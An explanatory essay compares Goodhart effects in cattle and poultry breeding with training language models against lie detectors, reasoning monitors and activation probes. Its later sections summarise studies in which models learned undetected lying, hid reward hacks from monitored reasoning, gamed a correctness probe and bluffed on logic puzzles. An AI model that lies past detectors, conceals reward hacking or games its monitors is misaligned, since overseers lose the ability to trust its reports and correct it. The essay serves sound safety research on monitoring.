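Group selection can introduce a second incentive. The breeder favours peaceful cages, but if only survivors breed, an aggressive hen that outlives her cage-mates may still leave more offspring, as long as the group's record remains good enough for selection. This fits the definition of a competing reward, but in Muir's experiment it was evidently too weak to prevent a large improvement. Neither method involved directed variation.

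### Natural selection against artificial selection

Breeders choose which animals may become parents, but fertility and survival determine how many offspring those parents leave. Natural selection can therefore work against the breeder's choices, even though it doesn't depend on the breeder's score.

In beef cattle, an inactive myostatin gene causes double muscling, which breeders who want more meat may favour. It also reduces fertility, makes births more difficult and lowers calf survival, van Marle-Köster and Visser report. Suppose breeders give carriers 30 percent more matings, but 25 percent fewer of their calves survive. Carriers then leave 1.3 × 0.75, or 0.975, times as many surviving calves as other animals, so the gene variant becomes rarer despite the breeders' preference. If help at calving reduces the loss to 10 percent, the figure rises to 1.17 and the variant spreads.

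Among animals with equal scores, natural selection can favour those whose scores are too high, even though it doesn't act on the score itself. Suppose two cows both have a predicted lead of 500 kilograms of milk, but their true leads are 300 and 700, so the predictions are right on average. If high yield reduces fertility, the first cow might leave three daughters and the second only two. Weighted by the number of daughters, the mothers' average true lead is 460 kilograms, 40 less than predicted.

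For a breeder who cares only about milk, the tendency of lower-yielding cows to leave more offspring is a weak competing reward. The breeder cannot counter it where the score fails to identify those cows, but measurements on the daughters can correct the marker equation later. There is no directed variation here either.

The same pressure can help a breeder who also wants healthy, fertile cows. John and colleagues list natural selection among the forces that limit proxy failure in ecology, and they treat agents' competing objectives in general as constraints on how far the proxy rises. A second incentive can protect the goal or undermine it, depending on what it rewards. Natural selection doesn't always protect a population. Muir and colleagues describe "Trojan genes", which increase an animal's reproductive success but make its offspring less likely to survive. Such a gene can spread until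 the population dies out.

### Owners who favour particular cows

People can deliberately distort the breeder's score. A farmer who hopes to sell a cow's sons as breeding bulls may give her better feed or housing than the rest of the herd, which raises her recorded milk yield without improving her genes. Geneticists call this *preferential treatment*. They first noticed it when bulls' daughters produced less milk than expected from the records of the bulls' mothers.

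Preferential treatment is not necessarily cheating, since owners may have ordinary reasons to look after a valuable cow. But when an owner does it to raise the cow's estimated breeding value, it is an adversarial Goodhart effect. It is also the clearest case of a competing reward in breeding, because the owner profits from a high estimate whether or not it is accurate, as long as the evaluation cannot detect the special treatment.

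Genomic selection at first made it harder to raise a cow's score by feeding her better. Dassonneville, Baur and colleagues (2012) explain in *Inclusion of cow records in genomic evaluations and impact on bias* that the early marker equations used only bulls, each with an average over many daughters. A farmer can feed one cow better, but can't do much about a bull's daughters in other people's herds. Extra feed doesn't change a heifer's markers either, so her owner has no easy way to raise her score if the evaluation leaves out cows' own records.

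Breeders nevertheless wanted to add cows' own records, because a larger reference population gives more accurate predictions and they expected fewer bulls to have daughter records in future. To see whether this would bring the bias back, Dassonneville and colleagues compared 11,884 French cows and heifers that breeding companies had chosen for testing with 7,032 cows that represented ordinary herds. They calculated every animal's genomic breeding value with and without the cows' own records, for both milk yield and somatic cell count, an indicator of udder infection that special treatment is very unlikely to bias.

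Adding the records raised elite cows' milk values more than ordinary cows' in all three breeds. In Normandes, the average increase was 0.41 genetic standard deviations for elite cows and 0.12 for ordinary cows, or about 242 and 69 kilograms of milk. In Holsteins, which had far more bulls in the reference population, the increases were 0.17 and 0.06. For cell count, the changes were small in both groups, at most 0.11 standard deviations.

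Preferential treatment is the most obvious explanation, but the researchers could not rule out that their model had underestimated the elite cows' genetic merit. A cow's own record also has more weight in the milk evaluation, because milk yield has twice the heritability of cell count. Even ordinary cows' milk values rose a little, which the researchers could not easily explain.

The bias can spread to other animals. If well-fed cows often carry a certain piece of chromosome, the marker equation will include the extra milk in that piece's estimated effect and raise the scores of other animals that carry it. Dassonneville and colleagues cite American work in which adding unadjusted cow records made predictions for young Holstein bulls more inflated and less accurate.

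Canada and a European consortium handled the problem by leaving cows out of the reference population. The United States included them early on and later adjusted the cows' records so that their genetic differences from their parents' average had a similar mean and spread to those of bulls. The adjustment cannot distinguish a cow that inherited unusually good genes from one that received unusually good care, because both perform better than their parents' average would suggest.

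Genomic testing also gives owners a new opportunity to treat heifers differently according to their scores. Breeding companies tested the elite heifers before their first calving, and Dassonneville and colleagues think it unlikely that those with disappointing scores received special treatment. If owners reserve the best care for high-scoring heifers, the milk records will make those scores look more accurate than they are, and retraining on the records will reinforce the errors.

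Farmers who give some cows special treatment come closer to adapting against the predictor than hens or natural selection do, because they see the score and change their behaviour in response. They have a competing reward, but they don't direct the genetic variation, because their behaviour changes the data used to update the equation and not the genes that calves inherit. Cheaper DNA tests should dilute the bias as farmers test whole herds, since most ordinary cows receive no special treatment.

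## A lie detector in the training of a language model

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) deliberately built a competing reward into the training of a language model, whereas nobody designed the one that leads owners to favour particular cows. They rewarded the model for lying whenever a lie detector missed the lie, and measured whether it became honest or learned to lie undetected.

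### The detector and the rewards

The experiment imitates a known problem with human feedback. Developers train chat models partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and people who don't notice a lie may prefer it to an unwelcome truth. Careful reviewers would notice, but they cost more. Cundy and Gleave tested what happens when a lie detector decides which answers get careful review, using a fixed rule to simulate both kinds of reviewer.

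They built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples, with the help of other language models. Each example contains background information for an AI assistant, a user's question, one true answer and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app's internal log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background information directly contradicts it.

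Five percent of the examples were used to fit the detector and another 5 percent to test the finished models, which left 58,500 for training. The detector is a linear probe on the activations at the last token of an answer, taken from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model with eight billion weights. Its AUROC was 0.993. The share of lies it catches, or *detection rate*, depends on the threshold. It caught about 70 percent of lies with false alarms on 0.1 percent of true answers, about 90 percent with false alarms on 1 percent, and more than 99 percent only with false alarms on more than 10 percent.

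A lie that the detector flags goes to careful review and earns −1. A true answer earns 1, and a lie that the detector misses earns 2. If the true answer in a pair has reward $R_t$ and the deceptive one $R_d$, the simulated reviewers prefer the truth with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t} + e^{R_d}}$$

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth in 73 percent of pairs. The same formula gives 12 percent for a detected lie, although Cundy and Gleave report 5 percent.

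These rewards do not favour lying as such. If the detection rate is $t$, the average lie earns

$$-t + 2(1-t) = 2 - 3t$$

which is more than the truth earns only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. At a detection rate of 70 percent, the average lie earns −0.1. A model that still lies most of the time at that rate must have learned to favour lies that the detector misses.

A developer might accept this risk to reduce the number of careful reviews, but the reduction depends on how common lies are. In the main experiment, half of the answers are lies, and a detector with a detection rate of 80 percent uses 54,600 careful reviews for 120,000 answers. The same number of random checks would catch 45.5 percent of lies. By Cundy and Gleave's formulas, the average lie would then earn a reward of 0.64, which is also less than a truthful answer earns. If only a tenth of the answers were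 lies and the developer fitted the detector on just 300 answers, the total would fall to 18,000 reviews. That many random checks would catch only 15 percent of lies, and the average lie would earn 1.55. With the detector, it would earn −0.4, as long as the model does not adapt.

### Learning from fixed pairs and learning by exploring

Cundy and Gleave first trained a copy of Llama to imitate the preferred answers, and then trained it further with one of two methods. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), each step makes the preferred answer in an existing pair more likely and the other one less likely. The model writes no answers of its own during this training, so the detector affects which answer in a pair is preferred but not which answers the model learns from.

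*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, so the model explores by writing its own answers. Cundy and Gleave trained a separate reward model on the same pairs to score these answers. The language model writes eight answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose seven truthful answers score 1 and one undetected lie scores 2. The average is 1.125, so the lie is 0.875 above it and each truthful answer is 0.125 below. Training makes the lie more likely and the truthful answers less likely. The changed model then writes the next eight answers, so the process combines directed variation with a competing reward.

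GRPO also penalizes drift. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, it maximizes

$$J = R(y,x) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$. This is the same quantity as the square of $d$ in Gao and colleagues' formula. The setting $\beta$, normally 0.1 in these runs, determines how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Neither method sends gradients through the detector, whose only role is to help label the pairs.

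### When the models became honest

Cundy and Gleave had another language model, GPT-4o, judge whether the trained models' answers were deceptive. It agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 answers. They examined three of the trained models in detail, on 100 test questions each:

| Method | Detection rate during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
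| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to over 85 percent when the detection rate fell below a threshold. Cundy and Gleave put this threshold at 70 to 75 percent detection in their main text and nearer 60 percent in an appendix, and they expect it to depend on the dataset. At detection rates above 90 percent, models with one, three and eight billion weights all ended up mostly honest. At lower rates, the results varied too much to show whether model size matters.

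Holding the model close to its starting point with a higher $\beta$ also kept it honest. At a detection rate of about 70 percent, deception approached zero as $\beta$ increased, but when $\beta$ was below 0.05, about 90 percent of the answers were undetected lies. At a detection rate of about 90 percent, $\beta$ mattered much less. This protection works only if the starting point is honest. Here the starting point was the copy that had learned to imitate preferred answers, which seldom lied, although the original Llama had lied in 22 percent of cases. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a strong penalty is practical for the most advanced models, because developers now train reasoning models with lower and lower values of $\beta$.

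With DPO, deception stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates and rose gradually as the detector got worse. This is roughly the result to expect from a model that learned only how often lies are preferred. At a detection rate of 82 percent, lies are preferred in about a fifth of the pairs, and the DPO model in the table lied in 15 percent of its answers. It seems to have learned little about which lies the detector misses. Changing $\beta$ made no clear difference.

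A high detection rate works partly because it leaves few examples of rewarded lies. Of the 58,500 lies in the training pairs, about 25,000 get the top reward if the detector catches 57 percent, and about 2,900 if it catches 95 percent. Cundy and Gleave measured what share of the undetected lies a reward model could classify as lies. The share was about 70 percent at a detection rate of 60 percent, 35 percent at a rate of 88 percent, and almost zero near 100 percent. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because as the detection rate fell from 88 to 70 percent, the share rose only from 35 to 55 percent while deception rose from about 25 to 90 percent.

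Honest behaviour at a high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that the model could not have gained from lying. A reward model that can learn from fewer examples might find the remaining opportunities to gain from it. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to do so, but larger models also make better detectors. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a model with one billion weights to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. Nobody yet knows which effect would be stronger in a much larger model.

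Developers can raise the detection rate by accepting more false alarms, but then they need people to check the alarms. In the main experiment, a true answer that sets off the detector still earns 1, because careful reviewers clear it. Cundy and Gleave also tried a version without review, in which every flagged answer earns −1. For 60,000 lies and a detection rate of 80 percent, this saves about 48,600 reviews. The results were similar up to a detection rate of about 90 percent, but above that deception rose again, as the penalty fell on more true answers. Cundy and Gleave describe these results as preliminary.

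The detector remained useful even against the model that lied in 93 percent of its answers. Nearly all of that model's answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above typical true answers. The labels recorded only whether an answer crossed the threshold, so training did little to push scores further below it. A developer could have caught many of these lies by lowering the threshold, though with more false alarms. A developer who looked only at the original alarms would have thought the model honest. Cundy and Gleave recommend checking for such undetected lying with a separate monitor that is not used in the labelling.

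### How much exploration matters

GRPO and DPO used the same pairs, labels and starting model, so comparing them roughly tests the effect of exploration under equal incentives. When the detector missed about a third of lies, most answers from the models trained with GRPO, which explore, were deceptive, while the models trained with DPO, which learn from fixed pairs, stayed mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to GRPO comparing several answers to the same question, which makes it easier to learn what earns a high score. DPO has only one fixed pair per question, so it has much less to learn from. GRPO usually performs somewhat better than DPO in other tasks too, but seldom by so much.

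The GRPO models also differed in learning from a separate reward model, which can score answers unlike any in the dataset but may score them wrongly. Cundy and Gleave tried a stronger reward model, trained on the exact rewards instead of the simulated reviewers' noisy choices. With it, GRPO produced honest models only at detection rates above about 75 percent, compared with above about 60 percent with the ordinary reward model. Both versions explored in the same way, so the quality of the reward model also matters.

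The amount of training also differed, with a GRPO run taking about ten hours and a DPO run about four on the same hardware. The learning settings differed, and GRPO included a small bonus for varied answers. With longer training, the DPO model might have moved further from its honest starting point. Cundy and Gleave also did not compare the methods at equal proxy scores. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, that kind of comparison had removed much of the apparent difference.

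A cleaner test would train a second model on a large, fixed set of answers, written once by the starting model and scored by the same reward model that GRPO uses. Researchers could then compare this model with the GRPO-trained one after both had drifted equally far from the starting model. If the GRPO-trained model still lied far more, exploration would be the likely cause.

Even with these confounds, the experiment shows that a competing reward does not always produce a deceptive model. The toxicity experiment did not establish whether gradients through the probe or the competing reward mattered more. In this experiment, no run had gradients through the detector, and some models still became overwhelmingly deceptive, so such gradients are not necessary for that outcome. But every run had a competing reward, so the experiment cannot show what effect exploration would have without one.

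### Whose activations the detector read

The detector read the activations of the original Llama, not those of the model in training. To score an answer, Cundy and Gleave gave the text to the unchanged original and applied the probe to the resulting activations. Two models that wrote the same answer to the same question would therefore get the same score, even if they had computed it in different ways. In this respect, the detector worked like a text classifier that used a language model's activations to represent the text.

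The experiment shows that training can change a model's answers in ways that such a detector misses, and that under other conditions the same rewards produce honest answers. It does not show whether a model's own activations would stop revealing deception if developers trained on them. Training on them could be riskier, because the model could lower the score by changing its activations as well as its text. It could also be safer, because the activations may contain information about a lie that another model cannot recover from the text.

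Training changes a model's activations, so a frozen probe may become less accurate even if the training doesn't use its score. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a case in which a probe's AUROC was 0.261, far worse than guessing, after reinforcement learning that had never optimized against the probe. The marker equation in the maize simulation likewise lost accuracy when breeders selected on true breeding values. Cundy and Gleave's detector cannot fail in this way because it reads the activations of the original model, which never changes. It can still fail on text unlike the examples used to fit it.

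### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can penalize what that text contains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. These shortcuts were *reward hacks*, ways to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, so the model could score higher by taking them without mentioning them. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Mentions of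 hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Such accidents also happen in production training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts that Anthropic exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's reasoning texts to the reward function. A penalty on activations might have a different effect, because a model can take a shortcut without writing about it but cannot produce an answer without computing activations.

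## Probes used as rewards and probes left out of training

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used probes as rewards to train Gemma-3-12B, a chat model with 12 billion weights, to correct its own mistakes. They report a 58 percent reduction in *hallucinations*, false claims that a model presents as fact. Other experiments that used a probe as a reward went badly, and some probes became unreliable in models that had not been trained against them.

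### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Gemma wrote long answers to questions about biography, medicine, law and similar subjects. One probe located the checkable claims in each answer, and a second estimated how likely each claim was to be false. If the estimate reached 0.7, Gemma received the claim again in a separate context and had to maintain, correct or retract it. For example, if the flagged claim was that a chemist was born in 1871, Gemma could keep that year, give a different one, or say that it did not know. A third probe graded corrections and a fourth graded retractions, and these grades served as the reward.

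All four probes are small attention networks, which are more complex than linear probes because they combine activations from many tokens. To train them, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, check about five million claims from Gemma's answers. It found 23 percent of the claims unsupported. Gemini then graded more than 650,000 of Gemma's attempts to correct or retract these claims. Only 15 percent of the corrections fixed the error, while 69 percent of the retractions withdrew the right statement.

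During training, Gemma wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. The reward for a correction was roughly the third probe's estimate of the probability that it had fixed the error. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers reduced the reward for retractions by about a third. Maintaining the claim earned nothing. The original Gemma also checked whether each response was readable and specific, and unreadable ones lost points.

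The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, just as Cundy and Gleave's lie detector read those of the original Llama. The model in training could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text. Prasad and colleagues chose this arrangement to make evasion harder. No gradients passed through the probes, and the reward did not favour false claims as such.

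### Where the 58 percent comes from

The trained model made 10 percent fewer false claims than the original even without corrections in its answers. Inserting each correction while the model was still writing the answer made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounts for another 35 percentage points of the reduction. The last 13 points come from the claims that the model fixed or withdrew.

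Answers contained about 64 checkable claims on average, and the original model got 17.5 of them wrong. With corrections inserted, the trained model made about 9.6 false claims per answer and dealt properly with 3.1 of them, but it also wrongly disowned 0.9 true claims. The 6.5 remaining false claims and the 0.9 disowned true ones add up to 7.4 errors per answer, 58 percent fewer than the original model's 17.5.

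Much of this improvement does not require training. By the same calculation, the untrained Gemma gets a reduction of about 31 percent when it has the same monitoring probes and inserts its own corrections. The trained model gets about 57 percent with one response per flagged claim, and the full 58 percent when the probes help choose among 32 responses. Training on the probes' grades therefore adds about 26 percentage points.

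The training also had an unwanted effect on true claims that the monitoring probe wrongly flagged, about one per answer. Gemma stood by 29 to 44 percent of these claims before training and almost none afterward, because the reward gave no credit for maintaining a claim, even a true one. Like a milk index that leaves out fertility, the reward left out part of what the developer wanted. The harm was small because false alarms were rare, and the 58 percent figure already accounts for it.

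Gemini judged the final results without the probes, but with the same prompts and tools that produced the labels used to fit the probes. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of correction, the probes will reward it and the evaluation will count it as a success. The researchers reduced this risk by auditing the labels by hand. Two further checks make simpler explanations unlikely. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it did not improve by saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9 percent of the time.

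### Whether Goodfire's probes still worked

Prasad and colleagues then ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose the best of 32 responses. The model fixed or withdrew about 55 percent of the false claims that the monitor had caught, the same share as when the probes ran on the frozen copy's activations. This is encouraging, but the test is not very sensitive, because the trained model already fixed or withdrew 52 percent with a single response. Even a badly damaged probe could not have lowered the share by much.

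The monitoring probes are a useful comparison because their scores were never part of the reward, although those scores did determine which claims the model practised on. These probes caught about 62 percent of false claims in the original model's answers and 61 percent in the trained model's. Neither the monitoring probes nor the reward probes show clear damage, so there is no sign that using a probe as a reward harmed it. But the two pairs of probes measure different things, and nobody reports how well the reward probes separate good responses from bad ones on the trained model's activations.

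The researchers also did not train a model on Gemini's own verdicts instead of the probes' grades, so the experiment doesn't show how much improvement the developer lost by using a proxy. They estimate that Gemini's grades for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,800 for the probes'. They think that correcting itself was easier for the model to learn than fooling the probes, and that further training could change this.

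### A correctness probe that failed as a reward

A more accurate probe failed badly as a reward in a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026). The project used a model with half a billion weights that solves number puzzles. For example, it has to make 62 using 97, 11 and 46 once each, and 97 − 46 + 11 is a correct answer. A program can check every answer exactly, so the researchers could compare the probe's score with whether the answer was correct throughout.

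A linear probe, fitted to the activations at the end of the model's reasoning, predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the answer would be correct. Using the probe to choose the best-scoring of 16 finished answers raised accuracy to 67.0 percent, from 54.9 percent for a single answer.

They then used the probe's score as the only reward in 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57 to 32 percent. Accuracy changed little during the first 20 steps, and most of the fall came after step 40. A second run started from an earlier version of the model whose accuracy was only 30 percent. Accuracy in that run fell almost from the start and ended at 17 percent.

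The second model had learned to sound methodical. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven features of its reasoning, such as numbered steps and the phrase "step by step". In the original model's answers, these features had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. After training on the probe, every answer contained at least three of them, up from 15 percent, and the correlation was almost zero. For the puzzle above, the model wrote an orderly introduction and then answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and does not equal 62.

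The collapse happened without any reward for wrong answers and without gradients passing through the probe. The variation was still directed, because each round of training changed the model that wrote the next answers. During each round, the probe read a frozen model, which the researchers then replaced with the latest version. Training could therefore have raised the score by changing the activations as well as the text.

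The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why Goodfire's probes held up and this one didn't. Goodfire used a larger model, far more labelled examples, more complex probes, extra checks on the text and a drift penalty that was nominally 20 times as strong. It also kept the original model as the reader throughout. Any of these could have helped. Probe accuracy before training did not predict which experiment would succeed.

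Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the program's score, which is at most 0.1 for a wrong answer. A model trained this way got 61.1 percent of its first answers right, compared with 58.3 percent for one trained on the program's score alone. The gain was not statistically significant when they counted one answer per problem. The method also requires an exact way to check answers, and a developer who has that has little need for the probe.

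### Pushing activations in the probe's direction

The same report includes an experiment that resembles editing a genetic marker. The researchers pushed the activation vector $h$ in the direction of the probe's weights $w$, replacing it with

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the push relative to the activations' usual length. This raises the probe's score whatever the model has written. They made the change at the end of the reasoning, let the model finish its answer, and compared the result with a push of equal size in a random direction.

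Before any training on the probe, the push did not reliably help. With $\alpha$ at 1, accuracy was 59.8 percent with the probe's direction and 57.7 percent with either a random direction or no push. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or 2, the probe's direction did worse than the random one. Someone who raised the score this way would get a causal Goodhart effect without any opponent or training, like the breeder whose edited calf gains six kilograms of predicted milk and no actual milk.

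The direction could still play a part in solving the puzzles. The model has usually done the arithmetic by the end of its reasoning, so an intervention at that point may come too late to matter. Similar doubts apply to other null results from a single intervention.

The failed training runs also fit the causal kind of Goodhart's law. A methodical style correlated with correct answers but did not cause them, so a model that adopted the style gained little besides a higher probe score. The failure is partly extremal too, because answers with so many features of this style were uncommon in the data used to fit the probe.

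Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the experiment after training on the probe and concluded that the probe's direction had begun to influence accuracy. Accuracy was 25.3 percent with a push along the probe's direction and 17.0 percent with an equally strong push in a random direction. But it was 23.7 percent with no push, so most of the gap came from the random push lowering accuracy. The original test used 97 problems, and if the repeat used a similar number, a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance.

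### Probes in models that learned to bluff

A probe can also become unreliable in a model that nobody trained against it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when rewards teach a model to bluff. They trained a model with three billion weights on logic puzzles that list facts and rules and ask whether a given conclusion follows. The model answers "derivable" or "underivable", and must support "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow, which a program can check.

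The reward deliberately left room for bluffing. An unproved claim of "derivable" always earned $b$, even when it was false. A correct "underivable" earned $r$, but only if the supporting list was valid, which happened with probability $p$. On puzzles where the conclusion does not follow, bluffing therefore pays better on average when

$$b > p\,r$$

The model began with $p$ at 0.77 and almost always answered honestly. In runs where $pr/b$ was well below 1, it ended up answering "derivable" on nearly every puzzle.

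Before this training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe to the activations at the end of the question, and it distinguished derivable from underivable puzzles with 99 percent accuracy. They never used the probe in the reward, and they applied it unchanged to the trained models. In the ten runs that collapsed into bluffing, its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, so it still usually scored derivable puzzles higher than underivable ones, even though the model now gave the same answer to both.

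However, the probe's original cut-off no longer worked, although its ranking of the puzzles was still good. Scores for underivable puzzles had risen so far that the probe classified 55 to 98 percent of them as derivable, matching the model's bluffs. A developer checking for conflicts between the probe's classification and the model's answer would have missed most of the false answers.

One set of runs separates the effect of bluffing from the effect of training as such. With $pr/b$ at 0.95, four runs paid for "underivable" only when the supporting list was valid. Four others used a lottery, which paid for it at random with probability $p$. The two rewards had the same average value at the start, but only the first gave the model a reason to write better lists. After 160 steps, the results were as follows:

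| | Valid lists rewarded | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers on underivable puzzles | 68–85% | 0–1% |
| Frozen probe, AUROC | 0.994–0.999 | 0.963–0.987 |
| Frozen probe, accuracy at original cut-off | 91–95% | 56–73% |
| Refitted probe, accuracy | 97.5–98.3% | 97.5–98.8% |

The frozen probe became much less accurate in the models that learned to bluff, although none of the eight runs had optimized against it. A refitted probe was equally accurate in both groups, so the models still represented the difference between the puzzles. A developer who had used the frozen probe in training might have blamed the same drop on the optimization. The random and true-value arms in the maize simulation help prevent the same mistake in breeding.

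Results were similar on harder puzzles. The original probe was only 90 percent accurate on these, and in six collapsed runs its AUROC was between 0.895 and 0.953. These results all come from one small model and an artificial task in which the truth depends only on the question. They don't show that a probe for deception would work equally well in a large model that generates open-ended text.

### Fitting data that confuse truth with the expected answer

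The logic model was almost always honest when the researchers fitted their probe, so the fitting examples gave the probe little basis for distinguishing "this conclusion follows" from "the model is about to say that it follows". This may be why the probe's scores moved towards the model's bluffs while still partly reflecting the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* examines this problem with a game that separates what is true from what the model is about to say.

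In the game, the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the false one. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe cannot succeed by recognizing a particular letter. Dylan Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave every rival a false answer. He then fitted one linear probe on conversations with allies only and another on those with both allies and rivals.

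When he tested them on new conversations with rivals, the first probe detected the true value with an AUROC of 0.006 and the second with an AUROC of 1.000. Both probes read the same layer of the same model, and training had targeted neither. A developer with only the first probe might conclude that the model had learned to hide the true value, when in fact a linear probe could detect it perfectly. The second probe was also fitted on about twice as many examples, but the difference in labels more naturally explains why the first probe's ranking was almost exactly backwards.

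In the paper, the probes from the previous section that did worse than guessing after unrelated training had an average AUROC of 0.376 across four models. (The 0.261 given in that section was the standard deviation.) Ambiguous labels could produce an average this low, but Jayabahu does not claim that they did in that case.

Refitting a probe can itself change the scores. Jayabahu gave an untrained Llama model 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, and fitted a new probe on the conversations with allies under each version. On conversations with rivals, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted once under another version of the instruction and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same conversations, although both had scored perfectly on new conversations with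 allies. The model's weights never changed, so the difference must come from how he fitted the probes.

Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it. When the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, frozen probes from the original game scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Freezing tests whether the old probe still works, while refitting tests whether a new one can recover the information. A developer who reports only one result can mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model, or the reverse.

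The prompt in the main game states the secret value, so the successful probe may just read a copy of it. That would explain why pushing activations in this probe's direction had almost no effect on Gemma's lies, making at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In the harder version, however, the value became readable only after layer 16, as one would expect if the model had to compute it first. This is some evidence that the probe doesn't just read a copy, at least in that task.

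### The same training with and without a penalty

To attribute a change to optimization against a probe, researchers need a second run that is identical except that it leaves out the probe. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, with a model that classifies birds in photographs. They placed every waterbird in the training set on a water background and every landbird on a land background, so the model could classify every training image correctly from the background alone. After ordinary training, the model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background was 51.6 percent, little better than guessing.

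They then added a penalty for relying on the background. First they computed the average difference between the activations for the same birds on water and on land. This difference gives a direction $v$, which can also serve as a detector of the background. If $s(h)$ is the model's score for one type of bird, the simplest version of the penalty is

$$\left(\nabla s(h) \cdot v\right)^2$$

which is zero when a small move along $v$ leaves the score unchanged. The training labels still rewarded use of the background, so the model had a competing reward as well as gradients that depended on $v$.

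When training penalized the direction that originally represented the background, the model began to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Without the penalty, the original direction hardly moved. The shift can reasonably be attributed to the penalty, because the model, images and labels were the same in both cases. Separating the effect of the gradients from that of the competing reward is harder, because both were present.

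The researchers responded by recomputing $v$ every 100 steps, so that the penalty followed the background as it moved. With this change, accuracy on the worst combination rose to between 93 and 97.7 percent, depending on the form of the penalty. Some forms left the original detector nearly perfect, while others reduced it almost to chance because the model stopped representing the background at all. Optimization against a detector therefore doesn't always ruin it. (Whether regular refitting is wise is in dispute. One comment on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* warns that it may produce models that are hard to probe.)

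A model may still contain information that a refitted linear probe fails to detect. In one test, the researchers used a method called LEACE to remove linearly readable information about the background from one layer. The original detector's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. Fel and colleagues therefore propose testing a trained model in stages: the original probe, a refitted linear probe, a nonlinear probe, a probe on another layer, and finally a separate model that reads only the input or output.

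They also trained language models against reward hacking, comparing runs that passed gradients through the probe's score with runs that did not. The penalty could suppress hacking in both. The original probe remained largely reliable without gradients but became substantially worse with them, although a refitted linear probe recovered the information. This is better evidence about the effect of gradients than Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiment, where the runs with and without gradients also had different incentives.

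Avoiding these gradients may protect the probe, but the model can still behave badly, as the number-puzzle model and Cundy and Gleave's deceptive models show.

The evidence for reading a frozen copy is promising but less clear. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained language models to be less harmful but equally useful. Rewards based on a frozen copy of the original model gave better results than probes they kept updating, and left the trained model easier to monitor. Freezing may not account for the whole advantage, because the frozen version also used a direction computed differently, from the difference between average activations.

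## Rejecting candidates compared with training on the test

A developer with a good detector can train several models without using it, test each one with it at the end, and discard those that fail, much as a breeder rejects calves with low scores. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that this differs in kind from training on the detector, not just in degree.

### MacDermott's example

In MacDermott's example, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) restates, a developer has a list of ideas for training an *aligned* model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. Only one idea in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail.

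Suppose the developer picks ideas at random and discards every model that fails. Of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of these pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of these pass as well. Half of the passing models are therefore aligned. In Bayes' rule, with $A$ for "aligned" and $T$ for "passes the test", this is

$$P(A \mid T) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

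Only 18 percent of models pass, so the developer needs five or six training runs on average to get one that does.

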